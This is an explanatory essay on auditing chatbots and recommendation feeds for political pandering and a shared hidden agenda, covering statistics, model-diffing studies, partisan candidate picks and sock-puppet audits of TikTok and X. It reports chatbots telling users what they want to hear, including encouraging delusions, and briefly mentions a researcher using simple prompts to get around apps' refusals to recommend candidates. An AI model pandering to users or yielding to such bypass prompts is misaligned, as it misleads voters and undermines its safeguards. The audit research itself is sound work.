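Asking both groups the same questions helps because much of the variation between questions then cancels out. Suppose again that half of the variation comes from the questions, and that the questions' average scores correlate at 0.9 between the groups. By Miller's formula, the auditor needs 157 questions, each answered ten times per group. If each group had its own questions, the auditor would need about 860 per group.

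An auditor who struggles to think of 157 really different questions about one bond can make a narrower claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on all questions like them. If the 20 questions are the ones residents ask most, a result about those 20 may be all the city needs. Variation between questions then no longer matters, and about 40 answers to each question per group are enough.

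### When the agenda is unknown

All this assumes that the auditor suspects an agenda about the bond. Often there will be no suspect, and the auditor has to search.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for comparing two versions of a model. An AI model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference between the versions. Another AI model then uses that difference to guess which version wrote each of a set of new answers. To test the method, the researchers secretly gave one version a personality trait and asked both versions about other subjects. For each of 36 traits, every run produced at least one correct description of the trait. However, the traits were concrete, and nobody had told the model to hide them.

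To look for a common agenda, the auditor could propose differences based on the retirees' answers and test them on the parents' and shop owners' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) suggests measuring how often each proposed behaviour appears at all and, when it does appear, how often it comes from the expected system. The auditor can find only what the questions elicit, so questions about weddings are unlikely to reveal an agenda about stadiums.

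In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for hidden influences on AI decisions about jobs, loans and university places. A model read 30 applications per task and proposed features that might matter. The researchers then added or removed each feature in hundreds or thousands of applications to see whether the decisions changed. They found known biases, such as gender bias, and others that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as a preference for Spanish speakers.

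Testing many candidate agendas will also produce false positives. If an auditor tests 200 candidates at the 5% level and none is real, about ten will pass by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues used the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 200 candidates, the auditor must test each at the 0.025% level, and the sample needed to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation rises from 1,570 to about 4,060 answers per group.

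Pope and colleagues used the less strict *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*. It uses each candidate's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme. The auditor ranks the 200 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × rank / 200, and accepts that candidate and every one ranked before it. Under standard assumptions, at most 5% of the accepted candidates will be flukes on average. That is acceptable for a list of leads, but an auditor who plans to accuse a company should want stronger evidence for the specific claim.

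The auditor can choose one candidate and test it on fresh data. This data must come from new questions, because further answers to the old ones would probably repeat whatever made the candidate look convincing. With only one candidate to test, the auditor can return to the 5% significance level and 1,570 independent answers per group. If the candidate fails and the auditor tries the next one on the same answers, the correction for multiple tests applies again.

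## What comparisons of chatbot answers have found

Most researchers who compare chatbot answers across audiences want to know whether chatbots tell people what they want to hear. As a result, we know much less about whether the answers all lean the same way, though some of the researchers' data could answer both questions.

### ChatGPT in users' own accounts

The most realistic comparison is the Princeton audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, which used 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts. It ran from October 31 to November 3 with participants in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races in the 2026 midterms. Some questions were about the candidates' positions, the current administration or local election news. Others asked whom to vote for, given the issue the user cared about most. Participants told the researchers which party they supported, but the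 researchers did not share this with ChatGPT, so any adaptation had to come from information ChatGPT already had about the user.

Turning memory on moved the answers towards the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, which is less than a tenth of a point on the judges' scale from −3 to +3. If the answers to Democrats and Republicans moved equally far, the gap between them grew by about 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasized. The judges found that ChatGPT explicitly recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on.

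Some answers shifted much more than average. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug costs got an answer that favoured the Democratic side (−1.5) without memory and a balanced one (0) with it. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer without memory and one recommending a vote for the Democrat (−3) with it. The researchers chose these examples, and some of the difference may be due to chance.

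The audit measures accommodation against a baseline of ChatGPT without memory, so the results don't show whether ChatGPT favours one party overall. The results are preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change as they refine their methods and data.

### Simulated users with political views

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had another language model play users who argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity or vaccine safety. The model took on five personas, from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, each in a confrontational, a curious or a sympathetic tone. The researchers ran every combination 100 times. The personas tried to win the chatbot over but never stated their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations.

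The apparent agreement could also have arisen because the simulated users gave way. The researchers used GPT-4o to check the conversations, and it classified the personas as holding their positions in more than 85% of runs in most conditions. Confrontational personas hardly ever gave way, yet they received the most pandering.

After each conversation, the researchers asked the chatbot factual questions, including whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT answered with a clear "no" in about 60% to 70% of its replies to the right-wing populist and in over 85% of its replies to centrists and liberals. Many of the remaining replies mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. But when asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said "no" to practically everyone.

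These comparisons also measure how much chatbots accommodate their users. The vaccine answers point the same way for every audience, but honest advice would too, so that consistency alone isn't evidence of a hidden agenda. Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly than most real people would.

Törnberg and Schimmel varied only how they described the asker. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, and the central comparison used 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree most. The models received a question either alone or after a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The researchers then checked whether each answer was closer to the survey answers of real Democrats or real Republicans. The ranges in the table cover the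 six models.

| Who is asking | Share of answers closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The Republican introduction moved the answers about eight times as far as the Democratic one, measured by their distance from the survey results. One likely reason is that the models already leaned left and had little room to move further left. Another possibility is that they treated the introduction partly as an instruction to answer like a Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel think this probably contributed but doubt it explains the whole difference.

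This experiment measures both accommodation and shared tilt. If the two stated identities count equally, each model's average must lie between about 50% and 68%. Against a baseline of 50%, the tilt shared by these two audiences is therefore at most 18 percentage points. The questions without an introduction suggest a tilt of 20 to 27 points, so an audit that used only those would overstate it. (The 50% baseline is debatable, since the best answers to 500 political questions need not divide evenly between two parties.)

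### When the chatbot may refuse

The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study had to choose from a list of options, but a chatbot in ordinary use can decline to take sides. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, counted refusals as a separate result. The study ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. A simulated user revealed a view in small talk, asked a question about the topic, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Baseline conversations skipped the small talk. Two AI judges scored the answers, and a human coder checked a sample.

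On abortion, the scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Each user held one of five positions, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The table shows results for four of the systems, and its averages count only answers that took a position.

| System | Refused | Lowest average for any group of users | Highest average for any group of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 | 8.4 |
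| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 | 4.1 |

All four systems moved towards the user's view. But Grok gave every group of users answers on the restrictive side of the midpoint, and Mistral gave every group answers on the permissive side, so both systems combined accommodation with a tilt shared across groups. DeepSeek's answers fell on both sides, depending on who asked.

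The refusals make Grok's tilt hard to interpret. The middle of its range is about 2.9 points below the midpoint of 5, but if each refusal counts as a 5, the tilt shrinks to about 0.4 points. The 2.9 figure describes the answers that took a side, while 0.4 describes what a typical user received. An auditor should report both, since declining to answer is different from giving a moderate view. The few answers that took a side may also be unrepresentative. When Timoneda gave the refusals whatever scores would most weaken the apparent accommodation, the result for abortion held only for GPT.

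A system can also adapt by answering some users and refusing others. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its abortion answers to strongly conservative users but refused 97% of the time with everyone else. An auditor who averaged only its stated positions would miss this difference in refusals. Google's Gemma 4 refused all 900 times.

All six systems adapted to the user's taste when discussing pineapple on pizza, but five of the six gave every user much the same answer on climate change and Nazism. Timoneda infers that the systems are able to adapt their answers on contested questions but follow a policy of not doing so. That seems right, though the policy could come from training as well as from a written rule.

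### Messages written for demographic groups

In the studies so far, the chatbot could choose its stance. *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) fixed the stance and let the audience affect only the wording. Three models wrote short messages supporting either fossil fuels or clean energy, with each message written for a given gender and age group. For the main set of 1,320 messages, the models were also given a US region and a theme, such as patriotism or human health.

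All three models wrote more assertively for men than for women. Islam counted words of certainty, such as "will" and "must", and hedges, such as "might" and "perhaps", and scored messages from −1 (only hedges) to +1 (only words of certainty). GPT-4o's messages averaged −0.06 for men and −0.19 for women, and the gaps for Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large were similar in size. In a smaller set of 48 messages, words such as "kind" and "caring" were especially common in messages for people over 65. One message for older men included the claim that clean energy would save them cash for fishing trips.

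This is accommodation in style, and the models were adapting to stereotypes of a group instead of views anyone had expressed. The study can't show whether the models lean towards either side, because Islam chose the sides. But an auditor could use its messages, which have a known common goal, to test a detection method. If the method cannot detect that the messages to young women and to retired men both promote clean energy, it will not find a hidden agenda either. This test would be easy because the messages name their cause. In a harder version, the models would have to promote clean energy without mentioning it.

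### A forced choice in nearly 500 races

In October 2026, the research studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarizes TechCrunch's report on the results. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT picked the Democrat in 97%. The models agreed in less than 10% of the races, so they cannot both have been close to neutral.

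Local opinion did not reverse either model's preference. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 cases (85%) in heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 (65%) in heavily Democratic ones. Both shares are lower than the overall ones, so the models may have adapted slightly to the district. The drop could also reflect differences between the candidates, since Grok was more willing to pick a Democrat when the Republican was caught up in a scandal.

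The test measures tilt but barely measures accommodation, because it did not vary the user and the district is at best a weak clue to who is asking. A further test with Republican and Democratic users could show whether both would get the same recommendation. They might well not, given how far Törnberg and Schimmel's models moved when the user claimed to be a Republican.

The two tilts seem to have different sources. At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated 30 of the races with web search turned off. GPT still picked 24 Democrats and one Republican, while Grok refused to choose in 27 races and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in the model itself, while Grok's comes from its searches and the sources they return. In the main test, 39% of Grok's answers drew on a Christian conservative voter guide. Each request to Grok also carried about 1,240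 tokens (words or parts of words) of extra input that the researchers had not written and could not read. Nobody outside Grok's developer knows whether that text affected the picks.

Earlier tests had placed Grok on the left. In a study described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, more than 10,000 Americans rated how 24 models answered 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republican and Democratic raters thought nearly all the models leaned left. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by one of the researchers, reports that the raters found Grok the most left-wing of the models released by late summer 2025. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that a *Washington Post* test on political issues also found that Grok leaned left. Grok may have changed between versions, or it may lean left on issues and right when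 it searches for candidates. An auditor should therefore not assume that Grok leans right on every task.

### Developer interface and consumer product

OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested a developer interface with a prompt that required a recommendation, and said the test did not reflect what people experience when they ask ChatGPT. A developer interface, or API, lets software send text to a model without going through the chatbot app. The app adds OpenAI's standing instructions, memory, filters and tools, and it may pass a sensitive conversation to a different model. Researchers often prefer APIs because they are cheaper and easier to automate. Törnberg and Schimmel used them for all six models, and Timoneda used them for GPT, Claude and Grok.

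In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how much the difference between the API and the ChatGPT app matters. A language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Half went through the API, and for the other half, research assistants copied the messages into the app by hand. They then graded the replies for bad behaviour, such as flattery or encouraging a delusion, and good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

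ChatGPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the app, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. OpenAI had presented the API versions as matching the models in the app. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations per combination and agreement between the graders was moderate. But if the direction of the difference depends on the model, an auditor can't correct API results with a fixed adjustment.

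The API version of ChatGPT-5 also changed over time, although its name stayed the same. In August 2025 it showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, but in October it showed more good than bad. An auditor who tests retirees' questions in August and parents' questions in October could therefore mistake an update for a difference between the segments.

Kirgis and colleagues did not test political slant, but researchers in other fields have similar concerns. The title of one study of standard tests of AI models states its conclusion, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which covers health advice, notes that researchers can imitate some of an app's settings through the API but cannot fully recreate the app, partly because companies do not document all its settings.

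OpenAI's objection is therefore a good one for outright recommendations. Both companies' consumer apps refused to choose a candidate in Convovo's study, and the Princeton audit found almost no recommendations in real accounts. However, Parikh later used simple prompts to get around the apps' restrictions, and the candidates the apps then chose largely matched the earlier picks. The Princeton audit also shows that an answer can favour a party without recommending anyone. A preference that appears in the API only under pressure might appear in the app as a difference in emphasis, but nobody can tell without testing the app.

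Many operators also build their assistants on the API. If the city's stadium assistant uses an OpenAI model through the API, ChatGPT's standing instructions do not apply to it. An auditor of that assistant would learn more from testing the API than from testing ChatGPT, and would learn the most from testing the assistant itself with the city's instructions in place.

### Testing for a common agenda

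The evidence for accommodation is strong, but the size of the effect varies greatly. It was small in real ChatGPT accounts, where the system had to rely on its memory of the user. It was large when users stated their political party or argued for a position, and it mostly disappeared on questions with a well-established answer. The studies used different models and scales, so nobody can yet say how much of the variation depends on how clearly users signaled their views.

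There is less evidence of a shared tilt, and most of it concerns a general lean to the left or right, which is too broad to establish an agenda. To test for an agenda properly, auditors would name a specific outcome in advance, such as the election of one Senate candidate, and check whether the answers given to every segment favour it.

The Princeton data could support part of this test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that memory moves Democrats' answers 0.15 standard deviations towards the Democratic side and Republicans' answers 0.05 towards the Republican side. If the two groups are equally large, the average shift towards the user's own party is 0.10, but the average of all the answers also moves 0.05 towards the Democrats, which is a shared tilt. An auditor can find this tilt by reporting the two parties' results separately. Detecting a shift that small would take about 6,300 independent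 answers per group under the sample-size formula given earlier, though asking the same users the same questions with memory on and off should reduce that number.

This would reveal only the tilt that memory adds. To detect any other tilt, the auditor needs an outside baseline, such as a list of the main facts about each Senate candidate, taken from voting records and campaign documents. If both groups regularly hear about one candidate's scandal and neither hears about the other's, the answers share a tilt, even if each answer is also slanted to please its reader.

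Bisbee and colleagues have published all their conversation logs, so anyone can look for facts that none of the five personas heard. The logs are imperfect for this purpose because the personas steered the conversations towards their own concerns. An auditor would do better to start with the factual questions at the end, which were the same for all five.

Miyazaki and Hall's study design could be used to test for favouritism towards one party. In 36,300 observations, they asked five models which party a voter should choose in a Japanese election with eleven parties on the ballot. The simulated voters differed in gender, region, type of area and policy views. An auditor could work out which party's published programme best matches each voter's views and use that as the baseline. Suppose one party is the best match for 10% of the voters, but the models recommend it to 25%, with a similar excess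 among men and women, in every region and across the range of policy views. That would be a tilt towards one party across all these groups. It could have an innocent cause, such as the party having a more detailed website than its rivals, so the auditor would need to vary what the models can find online.

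## Sock-puppet audits: simulated users on live platforms

A *sock puppet* is an account that researchers run to imitate a user and record what a platform shows that account. Auditors use sock puppets to study social media feeds because they can't question a feed as they would a chatbot, and its content depends on what the account has watched, liked and followed. To learn what a feed shows retirees, for example, an auditor needs an account that has behaved like a retiree for some time.

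### From housing audits to invented users

The method comes from field experiments on discrimination. In the 1970s, US government economists sent testers to landlords to find out whether they treated Black and white applicants differently. Researchers later mailed employers pairs of equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. One rejection proves little, because an employer can have many reasons for it, but a difference across hundreds of matched applications is hard to explain without discrimination.

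Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed doing the same to internet platforms. They begin with SABRE, a flight reservation system that American Airlines ran for travel agents. Agents noticed that the first flight listed was often American's own, even when it was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that it had built the system to get this preferential display. In 1984 a US regulator responded by requiring such systems to disclose how they ranked flights. SABRE had a common agenda because its ranking served the same airline whoever was searching.

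In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues compared five ways to audit a platform: reading its code, surveying its users, sending it automated queries, running sock puppets, and recruiting people as testers. They doubted that reading the code would be enough, because what a ranking system does also depends on the data it receives. Sock puppets give researchers much more control, but they thought legal risks would often rule them out, since inventing users is deceptive and automated access could violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They preferred human testers, though they found it absurd that the law might let people act like a program while forbidding software that imitates people.

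The legal position has since improved, at least in the United States. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) cites the opinion in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a case Sandvig helped to bring, as allowing researchers to break platforms' terms of service for research. Platforms can still suspend the audit accounts.

### Training an account and checking that it worked

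In a typical audit, researchers create accounts, train each one to behave like a member of a particular segment, and check that the platform has learned the profile. They then collect what the platform shows each account, label the content, and compare it across segments.

Creating a convincing account takes some work because a platform can infer a good deal about a user from their connection. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers rented a hundred American home internet addresses, set each account's language and time zone to match, and tested whether the browser leaked its true location.

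*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026) shows why the check on training matters. In a pilot, the accounts passively watched many partisan videos, but TikTok's recommendations barely changed. Yan and Wu then had each account search for five partisan channels, such as CNN or Fox News, and watch ten videos from each, every day for three days. The accounts did not like or follow anything, partly because fake likes could affect what real users see.

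To check whether the training had worked, Yan and Wu fetched each account's recommendations without playing the videos, since playing them would have trained the account further. An account passed if more than 35% of its recommended videos were political and its own side's videos outnumbered the other side's. Seventeen of the 20 trained accounts passed, four of them only after extra training. The nine left-leaning accounts that passed received on average 45% left-leaning and 5% right-leaning videos, and the eight right-leaning ones received 41% right-leaning and 6% left-leaning videos. If Yan and Wu had skipped this check and used passive watching, they might have concluded that TikTok does not tailor comments when it had only failed to identify the accounts' political leanings.

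This kind of check can also hide a common agenda. If a platform pushes right-leaning videos to everyone, left-leaning accounts will be less likely to pass, and the auditor will discard the accounts in which the push is strongest. Yan and Wu's audit shows no sign of this, since one left-leaning and two right-leaning accounts failed. But an auditor looking for a common agenda should report the failures by group and repeat the analysis with the failed accounts included.

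For the comparison itself, Yan and Wu opened the same 65 politically neutral videos from the 17 trained accounts and five untrained ones, and recorded the comments in order. Two accounts can see different comments by chance, so the researchers asked whether accounts from different groups differed more than accounts from the same group. They ranked all the pairwise differences by size and calculated

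*R* = (*r̄*_B − *r̄*_W) / (*N*(*N* − 1) / 4)

where *r̄*_B is the average rank of the pairs from different groups, *r̄*_W is the average rank of the pairs from the same group, and *N* is the number of accounts. *R* is near 0 if group membership makes no difference, and 1 if every pair from different groups differs more than every pair from the same group.

All the accounts saw nearly the same comments, but the order varied. *R* for the order exceeded 0.25 on more than a quarter of the videos. On some of the five videos examined more closely, right-leaning accounts tended to get more right-leaning comments near the top, while the pattern for left-leaning comments was mixed. This is evidence of accommodation on certain videos. Like other comparisons between groups, *R* cannot detect a tilt shared by all the groups.

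### TikTok before the 2024 election

In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (*Nature*, May 2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues compared what TikTok showed to simulated Democrats and Republicans. They chose TikTok because its "For You" feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so users' choices of whom to follow explain less of what they see.

Each week from the end of April 2024 until the election, the researchers created 21 new accounts, each on its own phone, and faked the phones' locations to place them in New York, Texas or Georgia. The supposed users were all aged 22 to 24. Republican and Democratic accounts first watched up to 400 videos, for a minute each, from channels that supported their party. A few neutral accounts, all in Georgia, skipped this training. For the next six days, every account watched whatever the feed recommended, at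 ten videos an hour and up to ten seconds per video. The researchers then wiped the phones for the next week's accounts.

*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that 323 of its 567 runs were usable. TikTok suspended some accounts as bots, and the Texas phones lost their connection in the summer, when nobody on the team was available to fix them. The researchers lowered the minimum for a usable run from the preregistered 500 videos to 150 because the accounts watched fewer videos than expected. To keep the comparison fair, they paired Republican and Democratic accounts from the same state and week and counted the same number of videos from each.

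The usable accounts received 284,093 recommendations. Three language models labelled the videos by majority vote as for or against either party, or neutral, using English transcripts, which existed for 26% of the recommendations. The researchers had people label samples of the videos without them and found that fewer were political, but that the political ones had a similar partisan mix.

TikTok adapted to both groups, and both groups' feeds became more partisan as the election approached. But Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favourable to their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favourable to the opposing side. These figures seem to be percentage points, because in relative terms Democratic accounts saw roughly twice as much opposing content as Republican accounts.

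From these two gaps one can work out the shared tilt. Ibrahim and colleagues score a feed by subtracting the Democratic-aligned share of its political videos from the Republican-aligned share, so the scale runs from −1 to +1. Let *c* be the share of own-side videos that Democratic accounts received, and *k* the share of opposing videos that Republican accounts received. If both gaps are shares of political videos, the scores are

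Republican accounts: (*c* + 0.115) − *k*

Democratic accounts: (*k* + 0.075) − *c*

Averaging the two scores cancels *c* and *k*, leaving 0.19 / 2, or about 0.1. TikTok therefore had a shared tilt of about 0.1 towards the Republicans, relative to a baseline of equal amounts of content for each party, as well as a good deal of accommodation.

Most of the imbalance in opposing content came from attacks. Democratic accounts saw videos attacking Democrats 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts saw videos attacking Republicans 5.8% of the time. Videos praising the other party were rare in both groups, at 2.9% and 2.3%. The opposing videos shown to Democratic accounts were concentrated on immigration, crime and foreign policy, while those shown to Republican accounts were concentrated on abortion.

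Labelling errors could explain part of a tilt this small. If 5% of political videos were neutral but the language models labelled them as attacks on Democrats, that alone would add 0.05 to the shared tilt. Ibrahim and colleagues had three students check 500 transcripts to guard against such errors.

### Popularity and supply

Popularity alone could explain the tilt if Republican videos were more popular. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of a feed that selects videos only by popularity. (The number is 39 in their methods section.) For each week, a model drew a random sample from the videos that the accounts had been shown so far, giving popular videos a better chance. The models used different measures of popularity, such as views, likes, comments, shares or the channel's followers, and some favoured recent videos.

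The real skew was larger than in any of the models, many of which leaned towards the Democrats. Democratic videos were more popular on most individual measures. The researchers calculated that the largest advantage Republican videos had on any measure would have to be 9.4 times as large to explain the skew.

The comments don't support another possible explanation, that real Democrats respond to Republican videos more than Republicans respond to Democratic ones and that TikTok had learned to recommend videos accordingly. Republican comments made up 12.9% of a sample under Democratic videos, and Democratic comments made up 8.5% under Republican videos. That difference could be due to chance, and it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if the explanation were correct.

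These tests rule out the simplest versions of the popularity explanation, but TikTok also has data that outsiders don't, such as how long people watch each video. The models also can't be used to determine whether there was more Republican material to recommend, because they draw only from videos that TikTok had already shown to the accounts. Ibrahim and colleagues say they cannot determine whether the skew came from the algorithm's rules, the supply of content or something else.

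Uneven supply also affected the training. The researchers matched Republican and Democratic channels by followers and likes, but eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators. The Republican training videos also contained somewhat more attacks, though not significantly so in statistical terms. If TikTok groups users by the kind of creator they watch, it may have treated the Republican accounts as fans of combative commentators and the Democratic ones as followers of officeholders. Part of the gap would then reflect taste in creators rather than party. This possibility is important because attacks account for so much of the gap.

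The researchers also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that their feeds had shifted towards their own party. This fits the audit's findings, but the sample was not representative, and people's impressions of their feeds are weak evidence of what the feeds contained.

### AI-driven accounts on X

Apart from their location, the TikTok accounts differed only in what they had watched. Many audits change more than that. Suppose an auditor compares a 25-year-old puppet that watches gaming videos with a 65-year-old one that watches gardening videos. If their feeds differ, the auditor cannot tell whether the platform responded to their ages or to their viewing.

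Morosini and colleagues designed their audit of X to separate identity from behaviour. They define the *policy-conditional signal response* as

Δ_π(*s*₁, *s*₀) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*₁, π] − E[*Y* | *S* = *s*₀, π]

*Y* is the outcome, such as the share of right-leaning posts in a feed. *S* is a signal the platform can see or infer, such as the user's age. The policy π is an account's rule for reacting to each post, and E is the average over many accounts. In an invented example, accounts with the tastes of a progressive voter see 10% right-leaning posts when their profile age is 25 and 13% when it is 55, so the response to age is 3 percentage points. Comparing the gamer with the gardener changes both *S* and π, so it measures their combined effect.

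Unlike real people, software can behave identically under two different profile ages. The researchers wrote 14 personas based on census data and the Pew Research Center's typology of American voters. They gave each persona's description to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which read every post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each persona controlled 80 accounts. Twenty had profiles that matched the persona, 20 had a different age, 20 had a different gender and 20 had a different location.

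The 1,120 accounts ran for 24 days from Election Day 2024 and saw over 200,000 posts. They spent half their sessions on X's algorithmic "For You" feed and half on the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The researchers used the Following feed as the baseline and defined amplification as

amplification = (rate in For You / rate in Following − 1) × 100%

Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the Following feed. Amplification of 23.3% raises that share to about 18.4% in the For You feed. The table shows how results differed between left-leaning and right-leaning personas.

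| Type of post | All accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Political | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Toxic | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |

A feed that only accommodated its users would have amplified left-leaning posts for left-leaning accounts. X's feed amplified right-leaning posts for both groups by about the same amount, which is what a shared tilt looks like. (The small negative figures for left-leaning accounts' left-leaning posts and right-leaning accounts' toxic posts could be due to chance.)

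However, X influenced the baseline too, because each account initially chose whom to follow from a page of X's suggestions. The Following feed contained more than twice as much right-leaning as left-leaning material, 14.9% against 6.5%. If X's suggestions leaned right, the comparison hides that part of the tilt. The mix of personas or the election result could also explain the imbalance. Because the For You feed includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, it may partly reflect what people on X were posting in the weeks after a Republican victory.

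*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in an earlier audit. It used data from 18 accounts run around the 2022 midterms, before major changes to how Twitter operated and its renaming as X. The algorithmic feed shifted content slightly to the right whether accounts followed mostly left-leaning users, mostly right-leaning users or a mix, though whom an account followed mattered more than the algorithm did. The tilt may therefore predate the company's present management, but two versions of an algorithm can also lean the same way for different reasons.

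### Effects that cancel in an average

Morosini and colleagues next asked whether a profile's age, gender or location changed how much of each type of post the algorithm added. Averaged over all personas, the effects were close to zero. Only two of 18 were statistically significant, and neither remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

The effects differed between personas in ways the averages did not show. For all six types of content, statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that the profile changes had no effect on any persona. Of the 252 individual effects, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice the 13 or so expected by chance. For left-leaning posts, for example, none of the three average effects was significant, but seven effects on individual personas were, some positive and some negative.

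If an older profile age adds 4 points of political content to a conservative persona's feed and removes 4 points from a progressive's, the average effect is zero even though age changes both feeds. An auditor who reports only the average will wrongly conclude that age has no effect on what the platform shows.

The study is better at showing that such differences exist than where they are. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a comparison of 20 accounts with 20 others has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. Recording more posts makes each account's average more precise but doesn't add accounts. Morosini and colleagues therefore call this part of their analysis exploratory. They also can't confirm that X inferred gender from a display name or location from an internet address, so finding no effect could mean that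 X did not detect the change.

### What a simulated user leaves out

GPT-4o may not react to posts as a person with the same description would. This matters fairly little for the comparison of ages, because the younger and older accounts share the same odd habits, and a constant error cancels when the researchers subtract one result from the other. It matters more for the amplification figures, because the model's likes and follows influenced what X showed. If GPT-4o plays a progressive as a caricature who reacts to every outrage, that account might receive more toxic posts than a real progressive's would.

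Duskin and colleagues avoided this problem by having their accounts follow people but never like or post anything. They also wanted to avoid spreading election rumours to real users. Passive accounts are plausible, since most Twitter users rarely post, but they show only how the algorithm behaves before it has any reactions to learn from. The TikTok and X accounts were also all new, so none of these audits shows how a platform treats a user with ten years of activity.

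Platforms also learn about people from their activity on other websites. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, had 100 puppets read news articles on other websites and then return to YouTube. The recommended videos became slightly more similar to known false claims in a browser that allowed tracking, but not in one that blocked it. The results are preliminary and the change was tiny (0.013 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1), but auditors would miss any such effect if their puppets never left the platform.

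Finally, the audited system may no longer exist by the time the results appear. Ibrahim and colleagues wanted to know whether the skew outlasted the election, but TikTok stepped up its bot detection after 11 November 2024 and they could not collect more data. The *Nature* article appeared 18 months later. Researchers can address this by repeating the audit, provided that the platform doesn't detect their accounts.

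### Puppets for chatbots with memory

The same steps work for a chatbot that remembers its users. To audit the stadium assistant, the auditor would create several accounts for each segment and use the retiree accounts to chat about pensions and grandchildren over a few days. After checking that the assistant had learned each account's profile, the auditor would start new conversations from every account and ask the same questions about the bond.

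The auditor can also skip the training by writing the memory directly. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested an AI agent that searched the web to answer election questions. Just before each question, the researchers inserted a hidden note saying, for example, that the user identifies as a Republican or works as a college professor. One group got no note, and another got a note saying that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk. The houseplant note works like a placebo. If it changes the answers as much as the "Republican" note does, the model is reacting to the presence of a note and not to the user's politics.

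Planted notes are easy to create and exact, but they test only what a model does with a given memory, not what a product would have stored. The product may store nothing, as researchers found when they tried to teach ChatGPT political opinions. An audit of the finished product therefore still needs trained accounts and a check that the product stored what they were meant to teach it.

With a chatbot, the auditor can check by asking directly. After the test questions in his scripted conversations, Timoneda asked each system to place the user on a political scale from 0 to 10, and found that the systems had inferred a general political identity from four statements. Asking at the end is sensible because a question about the user's politics could change later answers. Asking directly also avoids the flaw in checking a feed by its recommendations, since the auditor can confirm that the assistant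 recognizes a retiree without looking at what it tells retirees about the bond. A chatbot might still act on cues that it does not report.

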